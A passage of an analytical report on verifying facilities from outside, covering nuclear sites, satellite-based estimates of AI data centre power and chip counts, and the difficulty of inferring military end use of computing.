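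In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, the IAEA took samples at three places thought to be connected with the reactor. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one place contained many processed uranium particles, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. This conversion is an early step in making many kinds of reactor fuel, so the particles supported the case for a reactor but did not show what it was for.

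The evidence became much stronger after Assad fell. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Syria's new government told the IAEA in July 2026 that it had discovered nuclear material, and that inspectors were excavating at Al-Kibar by August. American officials had told reporters that the material was yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate. In September the IAEA reported about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal at a connected location, about 55 tons of it already in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026).

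The fuel rods are the best evidence so far of what Syria was building. The similar reactor at Yongbyon needs about 50 tons of fuel, so Syria had roughly enough for a full core. The IAEA also found that the fuel had been made in Syria, and confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction. Confirmation took 18 years from the American briefing, mostly because Syria refused to cooperate.

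The end use is still less certain. Britain once ran reactors on natural uranium metal for both electricity and weapons plutonium, so the fuel alone doesn't exclude a civilian purpose. Murphy lists the reactor, the fuel plant and a fuel store as undeclared facilities, but no reprocessing plant. But the IAEA's Rafael Grossi has said that some of Syria's activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons", according to Newsday. His judgement is reasonable, given the secrecy, the choice of design and the lack of a convincing civilian explanation. The American officials were also right in 2008 to express more confidence in the reactor than in the weapons link.

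### An enrichment plant at Kangson

In 2018 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California and the journalist Ankit Panda publicly identified a walled complex at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang, as a uranium enrichment plant. They relied partly on information from American officials. Satellite images showed a large hall dating from the early 2000s, and winter pictures suggested it was warmer than nearby buildings.

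A large, heated hall could also be a factory, and other specialists doubted the identification. In 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in an article for 38 North that the complex lacked infrastructure he would expect at an enrichment plant. He thought it was more likely to make centrifuge parts. That could explain the links to the enrichment programme and much of what the images showed.

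In 2020 the IAEA wrote that if Kangson was an enrichment plant, its history would fit the Agency's understanding of how North Korea's programme had developed. The Agency did not settle whether Kangson was one, and its inspectors could not visit to check because North Korea had expelled them in 2009.

In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges but didn't name the site. Analysts compared the rooms in the photographs with the shape of the main hall at Kangson, which North Korea had extended with an annex earlier that year, and found a good match. The IAEA also judged the photographs consistent with Kangson. By 2025 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi was referring to the undeclared enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon without the earlier conditional wording.

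This is strong evidence that Kangson was enriching uranium by 2024, though weaker than an inspection. It doesn't prove every earlier claim about the site, because North Korea could have made centrifuge parts there at first and installed working centrifuges later, in which case both sides would have been partly right. There is less doubt about end use, because state media said the site produced material for nuclear weapons. North Korea has reasons to exaggerate its output, but no obvious reason to pass off a civilian plant as a military one.

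Heinonen's argument shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from missing features. He had far more experience of enrichment plants than most image analysts, and his expectations were reasonable. But specialists have seen only a few such plants, and another country may build its own differently.

### Missile silos or wind turbines?

China's new missile silos were much quicker to confirm. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) says the search began with a short video of an exercise on Chinese state television. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used it to find a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where workers were building silos under inflatable domes. In 2021 Korda and other researchers found the same domes at three much larger sites in northern China. Together these sites had room for 320 silos, more than twice the number Russia was operating.

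Some Chinese commentators said that the first of these sites, near Yumen in Gansu province, was a wind farm. Gansu does have some of the largest wind farms in the world, and building either a wind farm or a missile silo field there involves digging many regularly spaced holes in the desert. But the holes near Yumen were about three kilometres apart, much farther than turbines usually are, and turbine foundations don't need domes over them. Within months, a wind farm would also have had towers and blades that any high-resolution satellite could see, and none appeared.

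US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the researchers' findings. It has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese weapons, but it also has its own satellites and other intelligence, so its confirmation did more than repeat the public analysis. Later images showed construction continuing as expected for silos.

A missile silo has no realistic civilian use, so once analysts had identified the silos, they knew the end use was military. At Kangson and Al-Kibar, they still had to ask what the uranium or plutonium was for, even after identifying the function. They could not tell from the silos how many missiles China would put in them. Korda writes that the silos indicated an "exponential increase" in China's arsenal, but a count of silos shows only how many missiles they could hold. Commercial images have not confirmed the Pentagon's estimate of how many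 China has filled.

Korda also describes a rare case in which analysts could check an estimate against an official number. In 2010, Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated from public information that the United States had about 5,100 nuclear warheads. Before they published, the government declassified the true figure, 5,113, which showed that they were off by about 0.3%. The United States publishes far more budgets, treaty data and declassified documents than China does, so this case is weak evidence of how accurate estimates for China are.

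### Comparing the cases

| Case | What analysts inferred | How someone checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumchang-ri | Reactor or reprocessing plant | Two American visits | Wrong about function |
| Al-Hasakah | Possible enrichment plant | Interview with its chief engineer and photographs | Wrong about function |
| Iraqi tankers | Chemical weapons shipments and renewed production | Searches after the invasion | Wrong about the cargo, and so about production |
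| Al-Shifa | Work on a nerve-agent ingredient | No independent inspection | Unresolved |
| Al-Kibar | Reactor, with less confidence about weapons | IAEA samples, excavation and discovery of fuel | Right about function; weapons link probable |
| Kangson | Enrichment plant | North Korean photographs | Right about function by 2024 |
| Chinese silo fields | Missile silos | US Strategic Command and later images | Right about function and end use |

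Three of these judgements were wrong, three were right about function and one remains in dispute. These cases don't show how often analysts are right in general, because they are famous for having led to a war, an air strike, a diplomatic crisis or a surprising discovery. Hardly anyone writes about an analyst who correctly identified a fertiliser plant or recognised that a suspicious building was a warehouse.

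Serious mistakes can also be missing from the known cases, because if analysts dismiss a covert plant as an ordinary factory, nobody may ever go back to check. Even a visit may come too late or reveal too little, as at Parchin and, for years, at Al Hakam. The known cases therefore probably include too few plants that analysts missed, but nobody can say how many were left out.

Analysts also made these judgements with different degrees of confidence. Calling Al-Hasakah a possible enrichment plant gave a reason to investigate, and such a suggestion can be reasonable even if the building turns out to be a mill. The claim that Iraq had restarted production was much stronger and deserves a harsher verdict. To measure an error rate, researchers would need to list judgements with the probability analysts gave each at the time, then check a random sample of the sites, including those analysts had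 dismissed as harmless.

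## Finding and measuring a data centre from outside

Analysts often know from the start what a large data centre is for, and the harder job is working out how much computing it can hold. The research institute Epoch AI describes the best-documented method in *Methodology*, which explains how it compiles its public database of AI data centres. Its analysts find a site, count the cooling equipment, use that count to estimate how much electricity the computers can use, and then estimate how many AI chips that electricity could run.

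### Finding the site

The search usually starts with a document or a rumour. Epoch AI's analysts learn of data centres from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, then look for the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land and buildings that resembled those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

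Permits are especially useful. Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the generators and their power. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But permits describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Many authorities, especially outside the United States, don't put permits online.

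Once analysts have a candidate building, they look for three features together: cooling units around it or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a substation nearby. American substations are usually open yards of electrical equipment, while Chinese ones are often inside plain rectangular buildings with only the cables showing.

The error at this stage comes from undiscovered sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American, and it probably misses many under 100 megawatts (MW), so if a place isn't listed, that is weak evidence that it has no data centre.

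### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system is a guide to IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Analysts first have to identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Epoch AI used manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

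IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit states that 144,480 gallons of water a minute can flow through the towers. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, so the permit implies a capacity of 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's result.

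The IT power must be somewhat lower than the cooling capacity. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site at its peak needs 1.2 times as much power as its computers alone, and that the cooling capacity lies between those two amounts. The computers in the Omaha building could therefore use between about 175 and 210 MW. For smaller operators, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.4, which widens the range.

Few sites have a permit that allows such a close check. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using the reference data, so this is a weaker test than predicting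 the power of new sites. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might have produced a believable number.

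Comparing several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a data centre's power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Such estimates are of maximum power, but average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

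### From megawatts to chips

Satellites can't photograph the chips. A company sometimes discloses how many it has installed, which gives the most reliable estimate. Otherwise Epoch AI assumes that a site holds the chips its owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened, and divides:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Memory, networking and other equipment share a data centre's electricity with the AI chips. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI accounts for this equipment by multiplying the chip's rated power by a single factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would therefore need 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 MW of IT power would run about 57,500 such chips.

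Analysts then multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. This lets them compare sites, but the figure assumes every chip runs at its peak speed for one kind of arithmetic, and actual work is slower.

Misidentifying a data centre's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than miscounting a cooling fan. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site had 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, or about 840 per megawatt. For 2028 it projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. An analyst who knew the site's exact power but misjudged the generation of chips could therefore be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two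 or more.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones, each with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In high-resolution images, the roofs in the West and South zones were crowded with cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling.

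Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the lightly cooled North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips, and left it out. Light cooling doesn't always rule out AI chips. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of them. The inference is safer at Horinger because Huawei put up the buildings on one campus, at about the same time and to nearly the same design, but gave only some of them heavy cooling.

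That left four buildings that looked finished, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces when each began operating. In a June 2025 image, some fans on the first building had coloured fringes. A satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so the fringes suggest that the blades were turning. In March 2026, what seemed to be water vapour was visible above the same building's towers. A second building had towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts didn't count it as operating until May, when its fans were moving and cars were parked outside. They added a third in August. The fourth looked complete that month, but a local government announcement put its completion filing in late September. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expected the building to open in December.

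Epoch AI estimates only 170 MW for the three working buildings. This is below 286 MW partly because the fourth building has not opened, and partly because the estimate assumes that about 76% of server racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone, the Horinger New Area. Applying that rate to all four buildings gives about 217 MW, which matches Epoch AI's projection for December. But Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average.

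To estimate the number of chips from the power, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips are installed four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

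Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the interval for Horinger's share would run from about 3% to 12%. Horinger is therefore clearly far smaller, and it probably has less than a tenth of the capacity, as Cottier and Bye write, though this is not certain.

Other evidence broadly supports the power estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its estimate of 286 MW with 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators, neither of which depends on counting fans. Xataka doesn't say whether these two figures include power for cooling. If they do, they point to somewhat less than 286 MW for the computers.

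The support for the chip estimate is weaker. Cottier and Bye point out that Horinger would have used about 11% of the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible. But they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings, so any error in those estimates would also affect the check. The assumed chip makes a big difference to the result. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and an analyst who assumed that its chips were as efficient as those in Omaha would have overstated its computing capacity by about three-quarters.

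A building still under construction has no cooling equipment for analysts to count. Epoch AI expects a fifth AI building at Horinger to open in early 2028, based on how long earlier buildings took. It bases the building's capacity on a report that the site can support 100,000 chips. The estimate for that building therefore depends much more on reported information than on satellite images.

Cottier and Bye write that the campus likely serves a diverse set of users and applications. They think much of it is for AI because Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Neither the documents they cite nor the images identify a customer.

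### Comparing images with announcements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in detail, whereas Epoch AI's database had 99 by late 2026. It looks more closely than the database at how to read the images and whether companies' announcements match them. It concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings, and leaves the calculation of computing capacity to Epoch AI. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

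One of the sites is a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the previous day supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images show unfinished foundations on 3 April and foundation work still going on in late May and June. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

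The other site is xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation inferred that a substation there could supply about 150 MW because it was about the same size as one that the local utility had listed at 150 MW. The utility's later announcement broadly confirmed this. Counting cooling units gave a much wider range for the whole site, about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW. The permits allowed 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35.

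The Federation thinks satellite images are better for following a data centre's construction than for finding one from scratch, since a finished hall may look too generic to recognise. It suggests research on thermal images, which might show whether a finished hall is running. HotSat-2, a new commercial satellite, can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

### Cold stores, mines and ordinary cloud halls

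Several other kinds of building share some of the signatures of an AI data centre.

| Building | What it shares with an AI data centre | What usually separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cold store | Large, plain hall; outdoor cooling units; steady use of electricity | Loading docks and lorries; few or no rows of generators |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Substation; heavy cooling; steady use of electricity | Fewer backup generators; company filings |
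| Ordinary cloud hall | Similar building, generators and substation | Much less cooling for its floor area |

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest sites to tell from AI data centres because some are as large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest had up to 500 MW. Electricity records wouldn't distinguish mines from data centres, since both draw power steadily day and night, as do aluminium smelters and chip factories.

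The owner of a cryptocurrency mine has less reason than the owner of an AI data centre to pay for backup generators, because a power cut loses the mine some income but interrupts no customer's work. But a lack of generators is becoming a weaker sign of a mine, because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they need at their peak, according to Epoch AI. An owner could also replace mining machines with AI servers and leave much of the site unchanged, in which case permits and company statements are better evidence than another image.

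Observers can tell an AI hall from a cloud hall by its cooling, as in the North zone at Horinger, but this method can fail, as it does with Amazon's standard buildings. Epoch AI expects designs without obvious external cooling to become less practical as AI servers use more power. If so, AI halls will become easier to recognise, at least among large sites.

### How small a site can satellites find?

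The Federation describes automatic detection of data centres as mostly conceptual so far. But in 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program, *Data Center Classifier*, that tries to recognise them in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the result doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

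The perfect score is stronger evidence if there were many large sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number. A program that misses one large site in four would still have about a 6% chance of finding all of them if there were ten, and practically no chance if there were a hundred.

They also give no false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the program mistakes for data centres. In a search of a whole country, this rate matters at least as much as the share of data centres the program misses. Large data centres are rare among large buildings, so even a 1% false-positive rate could make most of the flagged buildings false alarms, as with the covert plants in the invented country.

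Koopmanschap and Barten use the result to argue that satellite detection weakens below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they equate with 10 MW. They also point to cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. An array of towers would stand out on a building that small, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

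Three percent of a million buildings is still 30,000, so the argument works only if arrays big enough for 10 MW are much rarer than single towers. They probably are, but the survey figures don't show it.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. There are also many more candidates when smaller sites are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

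They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study. That study shows that sites of this size can be detected, but smaller ones might also be found with more effort or the resources of an intelligence agency. They think deliberate concealment could keep even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents from being found.

The threshold also depends on the chips. Cooling equipment reveals how much heat a site produces, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat, a general trend that Koopmanschap and Barten recognise. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 MW, and a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000. A limit expressed in H100-equivalents will therefore become out of date even if satellites keep finding every site above 10 MW.

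### Size without a customer

Analysts can usually identify a large site in the open as a data centre and estimate its power reasonably well, and its computing capacity more roughly. They are much less sure who uses it. A permit for the Omaha site confirmed one building's cooling capacity almost exactly, but Epoch AI still marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user as "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on a large campus in Inner Mongolia, describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok.

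AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. Epoch AI writes that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we sometimes still don't know who uses it, and what portion they use".

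## Data centres near defence and research sites

An analyst who knew exactly which chips were in Google's Omaha building would still not know whose work they were doing. AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers, whether they are training a chatbot, searching medical scans for tumours or picking out vehicles in drone footage, and all three kinds of work heat the cooling water in the same way.

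Cloud companies can also use software to divide one server among several customers and keep their data apart, and scheduling software assigns chips to whoever has paid for them. If one customer finishes training a model at noon and gives up ten thousand chips, another can be using them that afternoon.

A data centre's customers can be almost anywhere. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes about 20 milliseconds. That delay matters for share trading, but not for training a model or simulating an explosion.

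Governments usually want secret work done on separate machines, with vetted staff and no connection to the public internet. Amazon and Microsoft run separate facilities of this kind for American agencies. An outsider can at least look for a separate building, but its fence and guards would look much like those of other data centres. Armed forces also have plenty of unclassified computing, such as payroll and logistics, that can run alongside civilian work.

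### An Israeli army unit in a Dutch data centre

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic eavesdropping unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had begun using the system in 2022. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and from Israeli intelligence. According to the leaked files, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July 2025.

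Satellite images could not have revealed that the unit was a tenant, because it did not need a new building. The Netherlands is also more than 3,000 kilometres from Israel, so an analyst guessing the users from the location would wrongly have thought of Dutch businesses.

Even Microsoft, which owned the building, had an incomplete picture of how it was used. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It ordered a second review after the Guardian's report, and in September it said it had found evidence for parts of that report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. It then cut off some of the unit's services. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's files and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages.

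Such records are good evidence of who the customer was and which services it bought, but weaker evidence of how it used them. The Guardian's intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army to prepare air strikes. That claim depends on the sources, since a storage bill would look the same whether or not the recordings were used for that purpose.

The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A finding that the Dutch site held them would have been correct in July but out of date by the end of August, even though the building had not changed.

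### Machines at a weapons laboratory

Location is useful evidence of end use if military computing is much more common in that kind of place than civilian computing, as it is at nuclear weapons laboratories. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs American warheads. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and now relies partly on simulations to judge whether its warheads still work. The Lieber Institute notes that the simulation programme depends on El Capitan's computing power. The government says what the machine is for, so outsiders don't have to infer its purpose from its location.

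Not all computing at Livermore is for weapons, though. Before El Capitan switched to classified work in 2025, researchers used it to develop a tsunami forecasting system. The laboratory also uses Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design, for unclassified science. An analyst who assumed that all of Livermore's computers were for weapons would be right about most of the computing power but wrong about Tuolumne. El Capitan also stayed in the same place when its use changed, so an analyst who had classed it as civilian during the tsunami work would soon have been wrong.

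### China's listed supercomputing centres

China's national supercomputing centres are a harder case because their hosts don't have a stated weapons mission. In 2015 the US government put three of them, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) says the government did this because China's National University of Defense Technology, which it listed at the same time, had used American components to build the centres' Tianhe supercomputers, and because these machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

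The notice doesn't identify who believed it or give their evidence. Officials may list an organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against American security or foreign-policy interests. They don't have to publish those facts.

The government added four more centres in 2021, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for adding all seven, which is that they help China's armed forces, the modernisation of those forces "and/or" Chinese programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", readers can't tell whether officials thought the Jinan centre, for example, worked on nuclear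 weapons, worked on some other weapon, or served an army customer with no connection to either.

In a statement published with the listing, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said that supercomputers were vital for developing "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", including nuclear and hypersonic ones (Department of Commerce, 2021). Her claim is about what supercomputers can do, so it would apply equally to one used to forecast the weather.

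More public evidence existed about one of the chip companies, Phytium of Tianjin. The day before the announcement, the Washington Post reported that chips designed by Phytium powered a supercomputer at a military aerodynamics centre, where it simulated the flight of hypersonic missiles. The report identified the machine, its user and its task, so it was far more informative than the official notice. But it did not show what the four supercomputing centres were doing.

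China's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese technology and promised to protect the country's companies. It had reason to say this whether or not the centres did military work, so its reply is weak evidence either way.

The 2015 claim is plausible. The university that built the machines belongs to the Chinese military, and China has not held a nuclear test since 1996, so its weapons designers need simulations for the same reasons as Livermore's. However, this mainly suggests that some Chinese supercomputer runs weapons simulations, and doesn't show that the one in Guangzhou does, since weapons laboratories can have their own machines. American officials may have had secret evidence that the Guangzhou machine did.

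The centres' addresses, if they indicate anything, indicate civilian scientific use. The Guangzhou centre is at Sun Yat-sen University, and the Bureau lists a room in a university's institute of drug research as one of the Zhengzhou centre's addresses. The Shenzhen centre is also called the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. A university address doesn't rule out military customers, who can connect from elsewhere.

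### A weapons laboratory's computers in Michigan

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, plans to put computers about 2,000 kilometres away in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan. Its partner is the University of Michigan, whose regents approved the project 7–1 on 19 November 2026, according to CBS Detroit's *University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing and data*. On a map, the site would look like a university computing centre on the edge of a college town.

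The University of Michigan describes a federal facility of 240,000 square feet for national research, some of it classified, and an academic facility of about 50,000 square feet for unclassified research that the university can publish. Power demand would start at around 50 megawatts and could reach 100. The university lists cancer surgery, drug discovery and extreme weather among the applications of such computers. It also says that Los Alamos would use the site for "nuclear stewardship", meaning simulations to check that existing warheads remain safe and reliable. It rules out weapons production, nuclear materials and any part in real-time military operations.

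At an open house in January 2026, a student reporter asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the centre to support nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes", he replied, according to The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) adds that he described two computers, one reserved for restricted data on nuclear weapons, and said the research would include plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. In July, the university's president and the director of Los Alamos wrote more cautiously to a member of Congress that research at the site "could also address needs" of the laboratory's core mission, which is to provide nuclear deterrence options for the American military (Grasso, 2026).

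Epperson (2026) reports in *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* that Steve Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, has said its main purpose is to continue Los Alamos's classified work, including nuclear weapons research. Epperson also notes that neither partner has disclosed how much of the computing would go to that work. More than four-fifths of the floor area would go to Los Alamos, which roughly indicates the split between the partners but not the split between weapons and other research within the federal part.

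Critics have tried to fill that gap with the laboratory's budget. Jay Coghlan, who runs the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, points out that about $6 billion of Los Alamos's $7 billion a year goes to nuclear weapons research and production (MacGregor (2026), in *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear*). That share is a useful starting estimate, but the machines' time may not divide the same way, because the money also pays for making plutonium parts, which is expensive and needs far less computing than simulation. Coghlan also says Los Alamos would get ten times the university's floor area, but by the university's own figures it would get about five times.

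Both sides accept that the federal computers would do weapons research and that nobody would build a weapon in Ypsilanti. They disagree about whether the research would only maintain existing warheads or also help to design new ones. Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Epperson that the stewardship programme had recently begun to introduce new designs. He also thought the amount of classified work set this project apart from earlier collaborations. Ceccio calls maintenance and design "a continuum of activities". If he is right, even someone who could see which programs were running might struggle to tell maintenance from design.

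Joy Rohde, a historian at the university, writes that officials admit the university will most likely not know what Los Alamos is running (Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*). She contrasts this with the university's Cold War weapons laboratory at nearby Willow Run, where a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts. Rohde opposes the partnership in its present form, but the review she describes is a practical check that this project seems to lack.

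The choice of site has an ordinary explanation. The university says its Ann Arbor campus lacked the electrical capacity and other infrastructure, whereas the Ypsilanti site has access to high-capacity power and city water, and the township had already zoned the land for light industry and approved an Amazon distribution centre there. The finished building might be recognisable from above as a research computing centre, because its backup generators would cover only 10% of its load, but this would not reveal whether the centre was modelling weather or simulating warheads.

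### Commercial halls on air bases and nuclear sites

Analysts could also mistake a civilian data centre for a military one where companies build on military land. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make land available for data centres and to speed up their permits. The Department of Energy then chose four of its sites for private AI data centres and power plants. Two of them, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, also make or process materials for nuclear weapons. That October the US Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California, where it tests aircraft.

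A company has good commercial reasons to build a data centre at any of these places, even though it would look more military on a map than the one in Ypsilanti. The Department of Energy advertised the power infrastructure already on its sites and the prospect of fast permits for new power generation. Military bases offer large empty plots. The land isn't necessarily cheap, since the law on military leases normally requires a fair market rent, but a developer who can't find a big site with power may care more about building soon than about the rent.

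A data centre at Edwards is still somewhat more likely to do military work than one in a suburban business park, because the Air Force might well put a large computing centre of its own on a base, and a tenant already there would be a convenient supplier. How much more likely depends on the lease, which should show who owns the computers and might show whether the Air Force has any right to use them. The law allows the tenant to pay in kind as well as in money, so an analyst would also want to check what the Air Force receives in return for the land.

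A data centre's location can also matter legally, regardless of its end use. According to the Lieber Institute, location is unlikely to make a data centre's buildings a military objective unless they stand somewhere that already has military significance, such as a base. A company that moves onto a base for the power supply could therefore take on a legal risk even if it has no military customers.

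### Yiwu and the missile silos

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts, although American export rules barred their sale to China. It drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and by June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware reports that about 70% of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was to go into one state-owned data centre in Yiwu county, Xinjiang.

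Yiwu is in Hami, a prefecture that also contains one of the three silo fields researchers found in 2021. A map of the prefecture showing both sites would seem to suggest a link between them.

But the county's main town is roughly 200 kilometres from the silo field in a straight line, with the eastern end of the Tian Shan mountains in between. The data centre is elsewhere in the county, so its distance from the silos could differ by tens of kilometres. A circle with a radius of 200 kilometres covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Hami prefecture (about 140,000), so being that near the silos is not unusual in this part of Xinjiang.

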